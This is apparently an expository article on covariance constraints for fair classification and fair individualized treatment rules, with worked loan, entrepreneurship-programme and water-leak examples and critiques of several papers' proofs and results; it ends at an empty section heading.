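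In 2016, Zafar and colleagues attributed the larger remaining gaps to the small dataset, but their formula probably contributed too. It averaged false positives over everyone in a group, including people who could not be false positives because the police had arrested them again. About 48 per cent of the Black defendants and 61 per cent of the white ones had no new arrest, so a covariance of zero left the average false-positive error among people with no new arrest about 28 per cent larger for Black defendants. The 2019 version corrects this by computing the covariance only among people with the relevant label. It was also trained on 70 per cent of the data instead of 50, so the correction may not explain the whole improvement.

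These COMPAS rules used race as an input. Zafar and colleagues trained rules with and without race on records of pedestrians stopped by New York police, constraining both error rates. The remaining gaps were between 4 and 7 points in both cases, but also avoiding disparate treatment, by leaving out race, lowered accuracy from 72.6 to 64.2 per cent.

Reducing the gap between groups in one error rate can enlarge the gap in the other. In an artificial dataset where one group had more errors of both kinds, constraining only the gap in false negative rates raised the gap in false positive rates from 23 points to 64. Constraining both brought the gaps down to 5 points and 1 point, but accuracy fell from 81 per cent to 58 because the rule gave most people a positive prediction.

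A bank also cannot add demographic parity to equal error rates without making its rule uninformative when repayment rates differ between groups. Suppose 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women would repay, and the bank approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, in both groups. It then approves 78 per cent of men and 66 per cent of women. With equal error rates, the approval rates can match only if the bank approves people who would repay and people who would not equally often.

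### A convex version for people with a positive label

Equal opportunity is the requirement that people with a positive label get the favourable decision equally often in each group, or in other words that false negative rates are equal. One can approximate it by computing the ordinary score covariance only among these people. With $N_+$ of them, and $\bar z_+$ as their average attribute, the limit is

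$$-c\le a_+\cdot w\le c,\qquad a_+=\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}(z_i-\bar z_+)\,x_i.$$

The vector $a_+$ depends only on the data, so the problem is as easy to solve as the original one. The loss still includes everyone in the data.

In the earlier bank example, men averaged 2 units more on income and 1 unit more on years in the job. Suppose that among those who repaid, men average 1 unit more on income and the same on years. Requiring zero covariance within this group removes income from the rule and leaves the weight on years at 1, with an extra loss of 0.5. The demographic-parity version gave weights of −0.2 on income and 0.4 on years, with an extra loss of 0.9.

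This version has the same weakness as the original, since equal average scores among people who repaid do not imply equal approval rates. It can also reject a perfect rule. For example, if men who repaid score 5 and women who repaid score 1, the bank approves them all, but the covariance is large. The version with $\min(0,yf)$ is unaffected by how far correct scores are from zero, but it is not convex.

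Donini and colleagues' support vector machine uses a linear constraint of this kind, and Zafar and colleagues included it in their 2019 comparison. On COMPAS, it left a gap of 9 points in false negative rates at 64.9 per cent accuracy, while the misclassification covariance left 1 point at 65.6 per cent. On the police data, the linear constraint left a gap of 4 points at 73.7 per cent accuracy, and the misclassification covariance left none at 74.3 per cent. The misclassification covariance, which is non-convex, did slightly better both times, but two datasets are weak evidence.

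### Several groups and combinations of attributes

For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, one creates a yes-or-no variable for each category and adds a pair of inequalities for each. If category $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the people, its average score is $\mu_k$ and the overall average is $\mu$, the limits are

$$-c\le p_k(\mu_k-\mu)\le c.$$

The problem remains convex. A common threshold is much looser for small categories, but a threshold proportional to $p_k$ sets the same limit on how far each category's average can be from the overall average. The categories' covariances add up to zero, so with $c=0$ the last pair of inequalities is redundant.

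The constraint can handle several attributes by using separate inequalities for each, such as sex and race. Zafar and colleagues did this on the Adult dataset and reported nearly equal decision rates with a modest loss of accuracy. Their results list men, women and each racial group separately, so they do not show outcomes for combined groups such as Black women.

An invented example shows why that matters. The rule gives a score of +1 to everyone it approves and −1 to everyone it refuses.

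| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 160 of 400 (40%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Women approved | 240 of 400 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Total | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The covariance is zero for both sex and race, and the decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly for each attribute. Yet the bank approves only 10 per cent of Black women. Their low rate is offset by Black men's high rate in the average for Black applicants, and by white women's higher rate in the average for women. Because there are four times as many white women as Black women, a rate 10 points above average for white women offsets a rate 40 points below average for Black women.

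Zafar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for each combination. The covariance for Black women is −0.08, so a strict threshold would exclude this rule. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Seven attributes have 128 combinations, and requiring zero covariance for all of them imposes 127 independent conditions. With 100 features, usually only weights of zero satisfy them all. Many combinations will also contain too few people to estimate the covariance reliably.

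Single attributes still need their own limits when combinations of attributes are limited, unless $c$ is zero. The covariance for men is the sum of the covariances for all combinations that include men. With five yes-or-no attributes there are 16 such combinations, so a threshold of 0.01 for each allows a covariance of up to 0.16 for men.

In *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) address the same problem when sorting people into clusters whose membership should not depend on sensitive attributes. They penalise the worst covariance among single attributes and combinations of them. Their covariance uses the cluster assignment itself, so it equals their fairness gap exactly, just as the decision covariance gives the exact parity gap. To make the optimisation manageable, they replace definite assignments with probabilities, but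 they prove the equality only for definite assignments. They also weight each combination's gap by the group's size so that tiny groups do not dominate, but a tiny group can therefore still be treated very differently.

### Detecting leaks in water networks

Groups can also be defined by location. Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features*, asked whether a leak detection system serves all parts of a water network equally well. They divided each network into three areas and compared the share of leaks detected in each.

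The detector predicts the pressure at each sensor from pressure readings in the network and raises an alarm when any prediction is off by more than that sensor's threshold, which is learned in training. Strotherm and colleagues limited the covariance between the alarm and three binary variables, each indicating whether there was a leak in one of three areas. The problem was not convex because they used the alarm itself instead of a linear score. Some versions smoothed the alarm with steep sigmoids, and others used a search method that doesn't need gradients.

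The main experiment simulated leaks of three sizes at every node of Hanoi, a small network with 32 nodes and three sensors. Training used 40 per cent of the data and testing used the rest. With hand-picked thresholds, the detector found 85 per cent of the smallest leaks in the best-served area and 49 per cent in the worst-served one, a ratio of 58 per cent. For the larger leaks, the ratio was 64 per cent. Most of the fairness methods could raise the ratio to about 80 per cent, but this lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

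Very small covariance thresholds produced a detector that always raised the alarm and was right half the time. This is partly because Strotherm and colleagues computed the covariance over all records, half of which had no leak, so it compares alarms during leaks in one area with alarms at all other times. A good detector should have a positive covariance with every area. The three covariances add up to a quarter of the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a threshold of $c$ caps accuracy at $0.5+6c$. With $c=0.02$, no detector can be more than 62 per cent accurate, even one that treats all areas alike. Computing the covariance only among records with a leak, as in the equal-opportunity version, would avoid this cap.

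The best method on Hanoi maximised the ratio of the lowest to the highest detection rate directly, without using covariance, while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. It was the only method Strotherm and colleagues tested on L-Town, a more realistic network with 785 nodes and 33 sensors. Reaching a ratio of 80 per cent lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the smallest leaks and 1 point for medium ones. For the largest leaks, a detector trained for accuracy alone was already nearly perfect and fair.

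### Continuous attributes

The covariance formula also works if $z$ is a number such as age. The constraint then limits the slope of the straight line that best predicts the score from age, since that slope is the covariance divided by the variance of age. But a score can depend heavily on age even when this slope is zero.

Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65. Let $u=(\text{age}-45)/20$, which runs from −1 to 1, and let the score be

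$$f=0.25-u^2.$$

The bank approves everyone between 35 and 55 and nobody else. The covariance between its scores and age is zero, because scores rise with age up to 45 and fall afterwards, and the two effects cancel. A linear rule that doesn't use age could produce nearly the same decisions by rewarding earnings, if earnings peak in mid-career.

Also limiting the covariance with $u^2$, which is −0.089 here, would catch this pattern and keep the problem convex, because any fixed function of the attribute gives another linear condition on the weights. Dividing age into bands works too, and the covariance for the band from 35 to 55 is 0.125 here. With either method, the user has to guess which patterns to look for.

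### Limiting the share of variance explained

Komiyama and colleagues proposed in 2018 to limit the share of the variation in predictions that sensitive attributes explain. One first regresses every feature on the attributes $s$ and keeps the residuals $u$, the parts that the attributes cannot predict linearly. The score is then $f=\alpha\cdot s+\beta\cdot u+b$, and the constraint is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha\cdot s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha\cdot s)+\mathrm{Var}(\beta\cdot u)}\le r.$$

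A single number $r$ limits the share of the scores' variance that several attributes, categorical or continuous, together explain linearly. Rescaling the scores does not change this share. For one attribute, the share is the squared correlation between attribute and score, so a limit of 1 per cent means a correlation of at most 0.1 in absolute value.

A limit on the share of variance explained still protects small groups poorly. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a 1 per cent limit allows the average scores of two equally large groups to differ by 0.2. The average for a group with 1 per cent of the people can differ from everyone else's by about 1. The share also measures only linear dependence, so age explains none of the variance in the example above.

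The constraint isn't convex. With one attribute and one residual feature, each with a variance of 1, weights of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both give a share of 50 per cent, but their midpoint $(1,0)$ gives 100 per cent. Komiyama and colleagues' method has an optimality guarantee, but *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) reports that the guarantee may not hold in practice.

That paper uses a simpler method, which adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\alpha\|^2$ and needs a numerical search only for the $\lambda$ at which the share equals $r$. In linear regression, the residual features are uncorrelated with the attributes, so the penalty shrinks $\alpha$ without changing $\beta$. Suppose $s$ has a variance of 1, $\alpha$ is 1 without a penalty, and the residual part of the score has a variance of 4. The share is then 20 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent means shrinking $\alpha$ to 0.46,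 which requires a $\lambda$ of 1.18 per person and adds 0.29 to the average squared error. The paper reports better accuracy than the other methods it tried at the same level of fairness, but the finished model uses the sensitive attribute as an input, which the covariance constraint was designed to avoid.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* applies a similar limit when nobody has recorded the attribute. It looks for clusters in some of the features, estimates each person's probability of belonging to each cluster, and uses these probabilities in place of $s$. The clusters may not correspond to race or sex. For numerical outcomes, the paper tries several candidate features and keeps the clustering that gives the most accurate predictions. This could favour clusters unrelated to the outcome, because removing their influence does not reduce accuracy.

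### Distance covariance

Distance covariance measures dependence of any form. It compares pairs of people and asks whether those who differ more in the attribute also tend to differ more in their scores. With $(f',z')$ and $(f'',z'')$ for two further people drawn independently, the squared version is

$$\mathcal V^2=E\big[|f-f'|\,|z-z'|\big]+E|f-f'|\;E|z-z'|-2E\big[|f-f'|\,|z-z''|\big].$$

In the whole population, distance covariance is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent. For three applicants aged 30, 45 and 60 with scores of 0, 1 and 0, the ordinary covariance is zero, but the squared distance covariance $\mathcal V^2$ is about 0.10 when age is measured in units of 15 years.

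For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

$$\mathcal V^2=4p^2(1-p)^2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(P(f>t\mid z=1)-P(f>t\mid z=0)\big)^2\,dt.$$

Distance covariance adds up squared gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel as they do in the ordinary covariance. The earlier example had two equally large groups with the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 3. The ordinary covariance was zero, but $\mathcal V^2$ is about 0.07.

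A small positive value of $\mathcal V^2$ still guarantees little at the bank's own cut-off. If the groups are equally large, and everyone in group 1 scores 0.01 while everyone in group 0 scores −0.01, the parity gap is 100 percentage points but $\mathcal V^2$ is only 0.005.

*Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) adds the sample distance covariance to the training loss as a penalty. It also uses a conditional version, which measures dependence among people with the same label and so targets error rates. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that distance covariance works with both categorical and continuous attributes. The measure can also treat sex, race and age as one combined attribute, and a value of zero then rules out dependence on any combination of them.

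The penalty is not convex in the weights, even for a linear rule, because some pairs of people enter with a positive sign and others with a negative one. Computing it directly also requires the distance between every pair of people. For the 31,655 people in a 70 per cent training sample of Adult, that means two tables of about a billion entries each. Faster algorithms exist when score and attribute are both single numbers. Huang and Liu avoid the full tables by computing the penalty on small batches, and they prove that the sample penalty approaches its true value as the sample grows. In a small batch, the usual estimate tends to be positive even when score and attribute are independent. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) therefore uses a corrected estimate that averages zero under independence.

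## How is the constraint used for treatment rules?

A treatment rule determines who gets an intervention, such as a drug or a place on a training programme, to produce good outcomes. With suitable weights on the data, a linear treatment rule can be trained almost like a classifier, under the same limit on the score covariance. As with classifiers, the limit equalises the groups' average scores but can leave a gap in their treatment rates.

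### Only one outcome per person

A bank's records show whether each past borrower repaid, and a classifier learns to predict that label. A training programme's records have no equivalent label, because they show how participants fared after the training but not how they would have fared without it.

Let $A$ be 1 for a person who got the treatment and −1 for one who did not, and let $R$ be the person's outcome, where higher is better. Each person has two potential outcomes, $R(1)$ with the treatment and $R(-1)$ without it, but the records contain only one of them. The value of a rule $d$ is the average outcome if everyone were treated according to the rule, $V(d)=E[R(d)]$.

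Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, list three assumptions that make it possible to estimate the value from past records:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the person actually got.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got which treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- **Positivity.** Everyone had some chance of getting each treatment.

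The value is then

$$V(d)=E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=d(x)\}}{\pi_A(x)}\,R\right],$$

where $\pi_A(x)$ is the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ gets the treatment this person got. The formula uses only people whose actual treatment agrees with the rule, and it weights them up to represent everyone else. In a randomised trial the probabilities are known. In other data the researcher has to estimate them.

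Suppose a coin toss decided who got the training, so each person had a probability of one half of getting it, and the outcome is the number of months employed over the next year.

| Person | Got training | Months in work | Rule assigns training | If rule and treatment agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 | Yes | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | No | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | No | 6 | No | 12 | 0 |
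| 4 | No | 3 | Yes | 0 | 6 |

The fifth column adds up to 28, so the estimated value is 28/4 = 7 months.

Unconfoundedness is the hardest assumption to defend outside a trial. If interviewers admitted the most determined applicants and nobody recorded determination, participants would have done better than others even without the training, and the formula would wrongly include that difference in the programme's estimated effect.

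### From value to weighted classification

The last column adds up to 16, an average of 4 months. The two averages sum to 11 for every possible rule, because the rule changes only which column each person's amount goes in. Maximising the value is therefore the same as minimising the average of the last column.

That average is a weighted count of mistakes, in which the "label" is the treatment a person got and the weight is $R/\pi_A$. Person 1 did well with the training, so withholding it adds 16 to the count. Person 4 did badly without it, so assigning it adds only 6. Zhao and colleagues introduced this approach, outcome weighted learning, in 2012 and replaced the count of mistakes with the hinge loss, as in a support vector machine.

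The weights must be non-negative for the problem to stay convex. If some outcomes are negative, a constant can be added to all of them without changing which rule has the highest value. Chen and colleagues instead use the absolute value of the outcome as the weight and reverse the label when the outcome is negative, so a bad result with a treatment counts against giving it.

### Adding the covariance limit

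In *Demographic Parity-aware Individualized Treatment Rules*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2025) call a treatment rule fair if the treatment it assigns is independent of the sensitive attributes. With two groups, this means both groups are treated at the same rate, which is demographic parity applied to treatments instead of loans.

The paper illustrates the problem with an invented entrepreneurship programme meant to raise the innovation scores a panel gives to applicants. Half the applicants are women, and a characteristic $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both sexes. Admission changes a man's score by $5X-3$ points and a woman's by $5X-6$, because the panel's marks for admitted women are 3 points lower. The rule with the highest value admits no women and only the men with $X$ above 0.6, which is 40 per cent of them, although the paper gives the figure as 60.

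Since parity is not a convex condition, Cui and colleagues replace it with a limit on the score covariance. For a linear rule the training problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise over } w, b, \xi:\quad & \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,\xi_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & A_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i,\\ & -c\le a\cdot w\le c.\end{aligned}$$

This is the earlier support vector machine program, with the treatment received in place of the label and a weight on each person's shortfall $\xi_i$. It is still a convex quadratic program. With several sensitive attributes, each has its own threshold. A kernel version allows curved boundaries.

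Unlike Zafar and colleagues, Cui and colleagues let the rule take the sensitive attribute as an input. Changing the attribute's weight moves one group's scores up or down relative to the other's, so training can reach zero covariance by adjusting only that weight. This is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off, which is disparate treatment. The cut-offs equalise the groups' average scores rather than their treatment rates.

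The paper's stated goal is to find the rule with the highest value among those whose covariance is at most $c$. A positive threshold would have no effect on the problem as stated, because shrinking all the scores satisfies the constraint without changing any decision. The threshold matters in training only because the hinge loss penalises small scores.

### A second proxy that adds little

A score can depend on an attribute even when their covariance is zero, so Cui and colleagues also propose a "nonlinear" proxy. For each value $s$ of the attribute, it takes the covariance between the score and a variable that is 1 if the attribute is below $s$ and 0 otherwise. It then averages these covariances over the values of $s$ found in the population.

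That average equals the covariance between a person's score and the share of people with a higher attribute value, so limiting it is again a single linear condition. But covariances with opposite signs can cancel in the average, which makes this proxy zero too in the earlier example where the bank approved only people aged 35 to 55. Limiting the covariance separately for each $s$ would detect the pattern and keep the problem convex.

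For an attribute with two values, the nonlinear proxy is $-p$ times the ordinary covariance, where $p$ is the share of people with $z=1$. A limit of $c$ on the proxy is therefore a limit of $c/p$ on the covariance.

### What the theory covers

Cui and colleagues prove two main results about the trained rule. The first is that, as the sample grows, the rule's hinge risk (its average weighted hinge loss in the whole population) approaches the lowest that any rule in the kernel class can reach within the covariance limit. This requires the penalty on the size of the score function to shrink to zero, but more slowly than $1/N$. In the proof, the sample covariance may exceed $c$ by a margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

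The second result bounds how much value the trained rule loses compared with the best unconstrained rule. With high probability, the loss is at most an estimation error plus the extra hinge risk caused by the covariance limit. In the best case, the estimation error falls roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, but the extra hinge risk remains however large the sample is. The bound requires a Gaussian kernel, a rule within the class that attains the lowest possible hinge risk, and a "geometric noise" condition, which restricts how many people are close to the boundary where both treatments work equally well.

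Neither theorem covers treatment rates, so a rule can satisfy both and still have a large parity gap. The first theorem also does not guarantee the highest value among rules within the limit. Minimising the hinge risk maximises the value when there is no constraint, but it may not do so under the covariance limit.

### Simulations and an entrepreneurship programme

Cui and colleagues simulated 200 or 500 people with 3 or 50 characteristics each, and a coin toss decided each person's treatment. They tested every rule on 500 new people and repeated each experiment 200 times. Two of the four experiments used linear rules and an attribute with two values, while the other two used Gaussian kernels and an attribute with three values. All four used the nonlinear proxy.

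The proxy stayed close to its threshold on new people, so the similarity in average scores carried over to them. In the first experiment, with 3 characteristics and 500 people, the proxy was 0.023 at a threshold of 0.02 and 0.099 at a threshold of 0.10. Tighter thresholds reduced the gap in treatment rates, to below 10 percentage points in the kernel experiments, but they also reduced the treatment rule's value.

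For one set of trained rules, a figure caption gives gaps of 17.8 points without the constraint, 10.9 with it, and 1.1 when the rule ignores the attribute. The last two values are probably swapped, because the text describes the constrained rule as the fairer one, and in this simulation the best rule that ignores the attribute would treat about 25 per cent of one group and almost nobody in the other.

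The paper suggests plotting the gap and the value against the threshold $c$ and choosing the smallest $c$ at which the gap's slope exceeds the value's. In the first experiment, this gives $c = 0.151$. This choice depends on the units of the outcome, since measuring income in cents instead of dollars makes the value's slope a hundred times steeper. The paper also suggests choosing $c$ so that the treatment rule meets the four-fifths rule, which avoids the dependence on units.

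The real data cover 335 people who applied between 2011 and 2015 to Next 36, a North American entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates. The programme accepted 179 of them, and the outcome is whether an applicant was later involved in a startup. Cui and colleagues trained kernel rules with gender as the sensitive attribute and a threshold of 0.00001. One set of rules used only the interviewers' average score and the school's rank as other inputs, and a second set added race, major, earlier entrepreneurship and other details. The table gives the estimated value and then the gap in admission rates in percentage points.

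| Rule | Few characteristics | More characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.271 / 13.7 | 0.297 / 7.9 |
| Gender left out | 0.203 / 9.1 | 0.303 / 9.0 |
| Covariance limit | 0.267 / 7.8 | 0.297 / 7.1 |
| Nonlinear proxy | 0.220 / 6.6 | 0.262 / 5.2 |

With few characteristics, the covariance limit removed almost half of the gap while hardly reducing value, but with more characteristics it removed less than one point. A gap of 7 or 8 points remained in both cases, even though training had required a covariance of practically zero.

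Gender has only two values here, so both proxies impose practically the same constraint and should produce nearly identical rules. The paper credits the nonlinear proxy with a significant reduction in unfairness, but the differences between the last two rows probably come from tuning or from the random split of the data. The gaps are also imprecise, since each has a standard error of at least 5 points if the rule admits about half of 335 people.

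The estimated values depend on unconfoundedness, which is doubtful because the programme chose its participants. Two characteristics can hardly capture everything about an applicant that affected both admission and the chance of founding a company.

### A covariance penalty in a neural network

FairITR, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a neural network instead of a linear rule and can handle more than two treatments. For $K$ treatments, the network outputs $K-1$ numbers. A fixed formula converts these into a score for each treatment, and the rule assigns the treatment with the highest score. With two treatments, the network outputs one number, and its sign determines the treatment, as with a linear score.

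Training minimises the weighted loss plus two fairness terms. One is a penalty of $\alpha$ times the average squared covariance between the sensitive attribute and the network's outputs. The other comes from adversarial training, in which a second model, the adversary, learns to predict a person's group from the network's last hidden layer, while the network learns to make that prediction hard. $\beta$ sets how strongly the adversarial term affects the network.

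Chen and colleagues prove that if the network defeats the best possible adversary, its hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so the treatments are independent of group. The experiments, however, used a linear classifier as the adversary, which can do no better than guess once the hidden layer's averages are the same in both groups. If the network's outputs are weighted sums of that layer, their averages are then equal too. The linear adversary and the covariance penalty therefore both push towards equal averages, and the proof does not apply to either.

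The tests used data from an observational study of heart catheters in critically ill patients, a randomised email campaign, and a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin after strokes. Disparity is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates over all treatments. With two treatments, it equals the absolute parity gap.

| | Heart catheter | Email | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,735 | 64,000 | 19,435 |
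| Treatments | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensitive attribute | Private insurance | Bought women's goods in past year | Lives in a rich country |
| Disparity, ordinary methods | 0.046 to 0.100 | 0.169 to 0.498 | 0.067 to 0.224 |
| Disparity, attribute left out | 0.045 to 0.108 | 0.212 to 0.478 | 0.044 to 0.076 |
| Disparity, FairITR | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| Value, ordinary methods | 0.345 to 0.362 | 0.183 to 0.184 | 0.373 to 0.379 |
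| Value, FairITR | 0.357 | 0.183 | 0.384 |

FairITR had a smaller disparity than every ordinary method on all three datasets, with little or no loss of value. Leaving the attribute out reduced the disparity a good deal on the stroke data, but raised it for two of the four methods on the heart data.

The email data provide little evidence about how much fairness reduces a rule's value. The ten methods tested on them had disparities from 0.03 to 0.50, yet their values all lay between 0.1825 and 0.1840. When such different rules produce nearly the same outcomes, a fair rule will appear to lose little value.

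Chen and colleagues also removed each fairness term in turn on the email and stroke data. Either term alone reduced the disparity, and the two together reduced it most, while the value fell by less than 1 per cent relative to training with neither. On the email data, increasing the covariance penalty steadily lowered the disparity, to just under 0.05 at $\alpha=2$ and about 0.02 at $\alpha=10$, but the loss of value was more noticeable above $\alpha=2$. With the adversary, disparity was lowest at $\beta=0.05$ and generally rose again at higher settings, perhaps because adversarial training became unstable. The covariance term is thus easier to tune than the adversary, although it does not guarantee anything about treatment rates in this model.

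### Equalising the treatment rates themselves

Two other papers from the same research team drop the covariance constraint and instead correct a rule after training. Both corrections require data on each person's group.

*Optimal Transport Learning* (Cui, Ji and colleagues, 2025) moves each group's scores to a common distribution. Each person keeps their rank within their group, and their new score is the average of all groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. In the earlier example, the men scored 4, 6, 7 and 8 and the women 1, 2, 3 and 5. After the move, both groups have scores of 2.5, 4, 5 and 6.5, so their treatment rates are equal at every cut-off.

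The loss of value is at most a constant times the root mean squared distance between the old and new scores. This bound makes sense only for scores on a fixed scale, such as that of the treatment effect, because rescaling the scores changes the bound but no decision. For partial fairness, one can mix the old and new scores, giving the old score more weight the more the treatment matters to a person, so that the decisions that change are mainly those with little effect on outcomes. A user can adjust the mixture until the treatment rule just meets the four-fifths rule.

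Parity can hold even when the groups have different score distributions. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, give an example in which the treatment effect is equally likely to be 2 or −2 in one group and 6 or −2 in the other. Treating everyone who benefits means treating half of each group, so parity holds. But the average effects are 0 and 2, so a covariance limit would reject this rule if the treatment effect were used as the score.

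Their own method works with the rates directly. With $\delta(x)$ as the treatment effect for someone with characteristics $x$, and $p$ as group 1's share of the population, the best rule under parity treats

$$\text{group 1 if } \delta(x)>\frac{\omega}{p},\qquad \text{group 0 if } \delta(x)>-\frac{\omega}{1-p}.$$

A one-dimensional search finds the number $\omega$ that makes the rates equal or brings the gap within a chosen tolerance. Parity is exact if the true effects are known but only approximate when a neural network estimates them, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

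In the entrepreneurship example, the rule admits women who would lose less than 1.5 points and men who would gain more than 1.5. Each condition means that $X$ is above 0.9, so the programme admits 10 per cent of each sex. The average gain per applicant, as the panel measures it, falls from 0.2 points to 0.025.

### Efficient rules and equal outcomes

Viviano and Bradic put efficiency first in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020). According to *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), their method finds every rule that can't be changed to make one group better off without making another worse off, then picks the fairest of them. The user can choose the measure of unfairness. One option, predictive parity, compares the average outcome of treated people in each group with that of all treated people. The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, so the problem is no longer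 convex.

This approach never makes every group worse off for the sake of equality, but it may leave few rules to choose from. In the entrepreneurship example, if the rule may take sex into account and places are unlimited, only one rule is efficient as judged by the panel's marks, and it admits 40 per cent of the men and no women.

Equal treatment can also lead to unequal outcomes. Bian and colleagues describe a job-training programme that admits people equally but that some participants cannot finish because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. In the training data they analysed, one demographic group was nearly 20 per cent less likely than another to get an internship.

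The literature uses "action fairness" for two conditions. Frauen and colleagues use it to mean demographic parity. Their 2024 method learns a representation of people that hides their group, then trains a rule on that representation. For Bian and colleagues, the term can mean that people with the same characteristics have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. A rule that doesn't use group membership meets this condition, but its treatment rates can still differ between groups. Bian and colleagues' "outcome fairness" requires the same expected outcome for people with the same characteristics.

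The two goals can be incompatible. Suppose that among people with the same characteristics, men find a job with probability 0.5 without training and 0.7 with it, and women with probability 0.3 and 0.6. Training everyone leaves a gap of 10 percentage points, and no other training probability shared by both sexes would close it. Training all the women and a random half of the men gives both sexes a probability of 0.6, but treats them differently. Bian and colleagues derive conditions under which a rule can satisfy both goals, and otherwise look for compromises between the two kinds of fairness and the rule's value.

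### When need or benefit differs

Equal treatment rates can hurt people if one group needs a treatment more or benefits more from it. In the entrepreneurship example, if the panel's marks are accurate, the women admitted under parity lose 1.25 points each on average, and three quarters of the men who would have benefited are turned away.

Cui and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that the measured outcomes may be biased. For instance, if a physician gives minority patients lower health scores, free medical care looks less useful for them. A rule trained on those scores then withholds care from people who would benefit from it.

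Parity does not fully undo such a bias, as the entrepreneurship example shows. Suppose the panel marks admitted women down by 3 points without reason, so admission actually changes everyone's score by $5X-3$. The table gives the average gain per applicant under both assumptions.

| Rule | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gain if marks are accurate | Gain if marks are biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
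| Highest measured value | 40% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Highest measured value under parity | 10% | 10% | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Parity with the first rule's number of places | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Highest value with unbiased marks | 40% | 40% | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Even with biased marks, the parity rule in the second row does slightly worse than the rule that admits no women. It equalises the rates, but the biased marks still make admission look less useful than it is, so the programme admits too few people. With a fixed number of places, as in the third row, parity raises the true gain by half. The case for parity is therefore stronger when the number of places is fixed than when the rule also decides how many people to treat.

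If the marks are accurate but one group receives worse treatment, a different remedy is needed, because giving more people poor care does not improve the care. Cui and colleagues cite the much higher rate of pregnancy-related deaths among Black women in the United States as an example of such a disparity.

The 2026 paper also offers conditional demographic parity, which requires equal treatment rates only among people who share a "legitimate" feature, such as poverty level or credit grade. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have a severe illness, and a hospital treats exactly those patients. The groups' overall treatment rates differ by 20 percentage points, but conditional parity holds because both groups have a rate of 100 per cent among the severely ill and zero among everyone else. The corresponding covariance constraint limits the score covariance separately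 within each level of severity, much as the earlier version for equal opportunity limits it among people with a positive label.

Policymakers have to decide which features are legitimate, and a feature can be biased in the same way as an outcome. If doctors diagnose an illness less often in one group, that group's recorded need is too low, and conditional parity allows the lower treatment rate that results.

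## Who gains and who loses when decision rates are equalised this way?

When a covariance constraint equalises decision rates, it mostly benefits people whose other features resemble the disadvantaged group's, including some members of the favoured group. Members of the disadvantaged group who lack those features can lose. Rates can also become equal because the favoured group gets fewer favourable decisions and nobody gets more. A favourable decision can also harm the person who receives it, such as a borrower who fails to repay a loan.

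### Features that stand in for the attribute

A rule that cannot use sex can only raise women's average score to men's through features on which the sexes differ, whether or not those features predict repayment. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also records hair length, which is unrelated to repayment, and women's hair is on average 2 units longer than men's. Ordinary training gives hair length no weight. Its covariance with the attribute is $0.25\times(-2)=-0.5$, so the vector $a$ becomes $(0.5, 0.25, -0.5)$. If the extra loss is still half the squared distance from the ordinary weights, the results are as follows.

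| | Income | Years in job | Hair length | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero covariance, hair length not recorded | −0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 |
| Zero covariance, hair length recorded | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

When hair length is recorded, the constraint reduces accuracy less and the weight on income stays positive. But a unit of hair length adds twice as much to the score as a unit of income, so a woman with short hair scores lower than an otherwise identical woman with long hair.

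Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not in decisions. They point out that these methods give organisations a reason to collect features that predict only group membership. If the features reveal the attribute completely, a flexible enough rule can reconstruct it and treat the groups as differently as a rule that uses the attribute directly. A linear rule needs only one feature that matches the attribute exactly, because the weight on that feature then gives one group a bonus.

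### Who changes places

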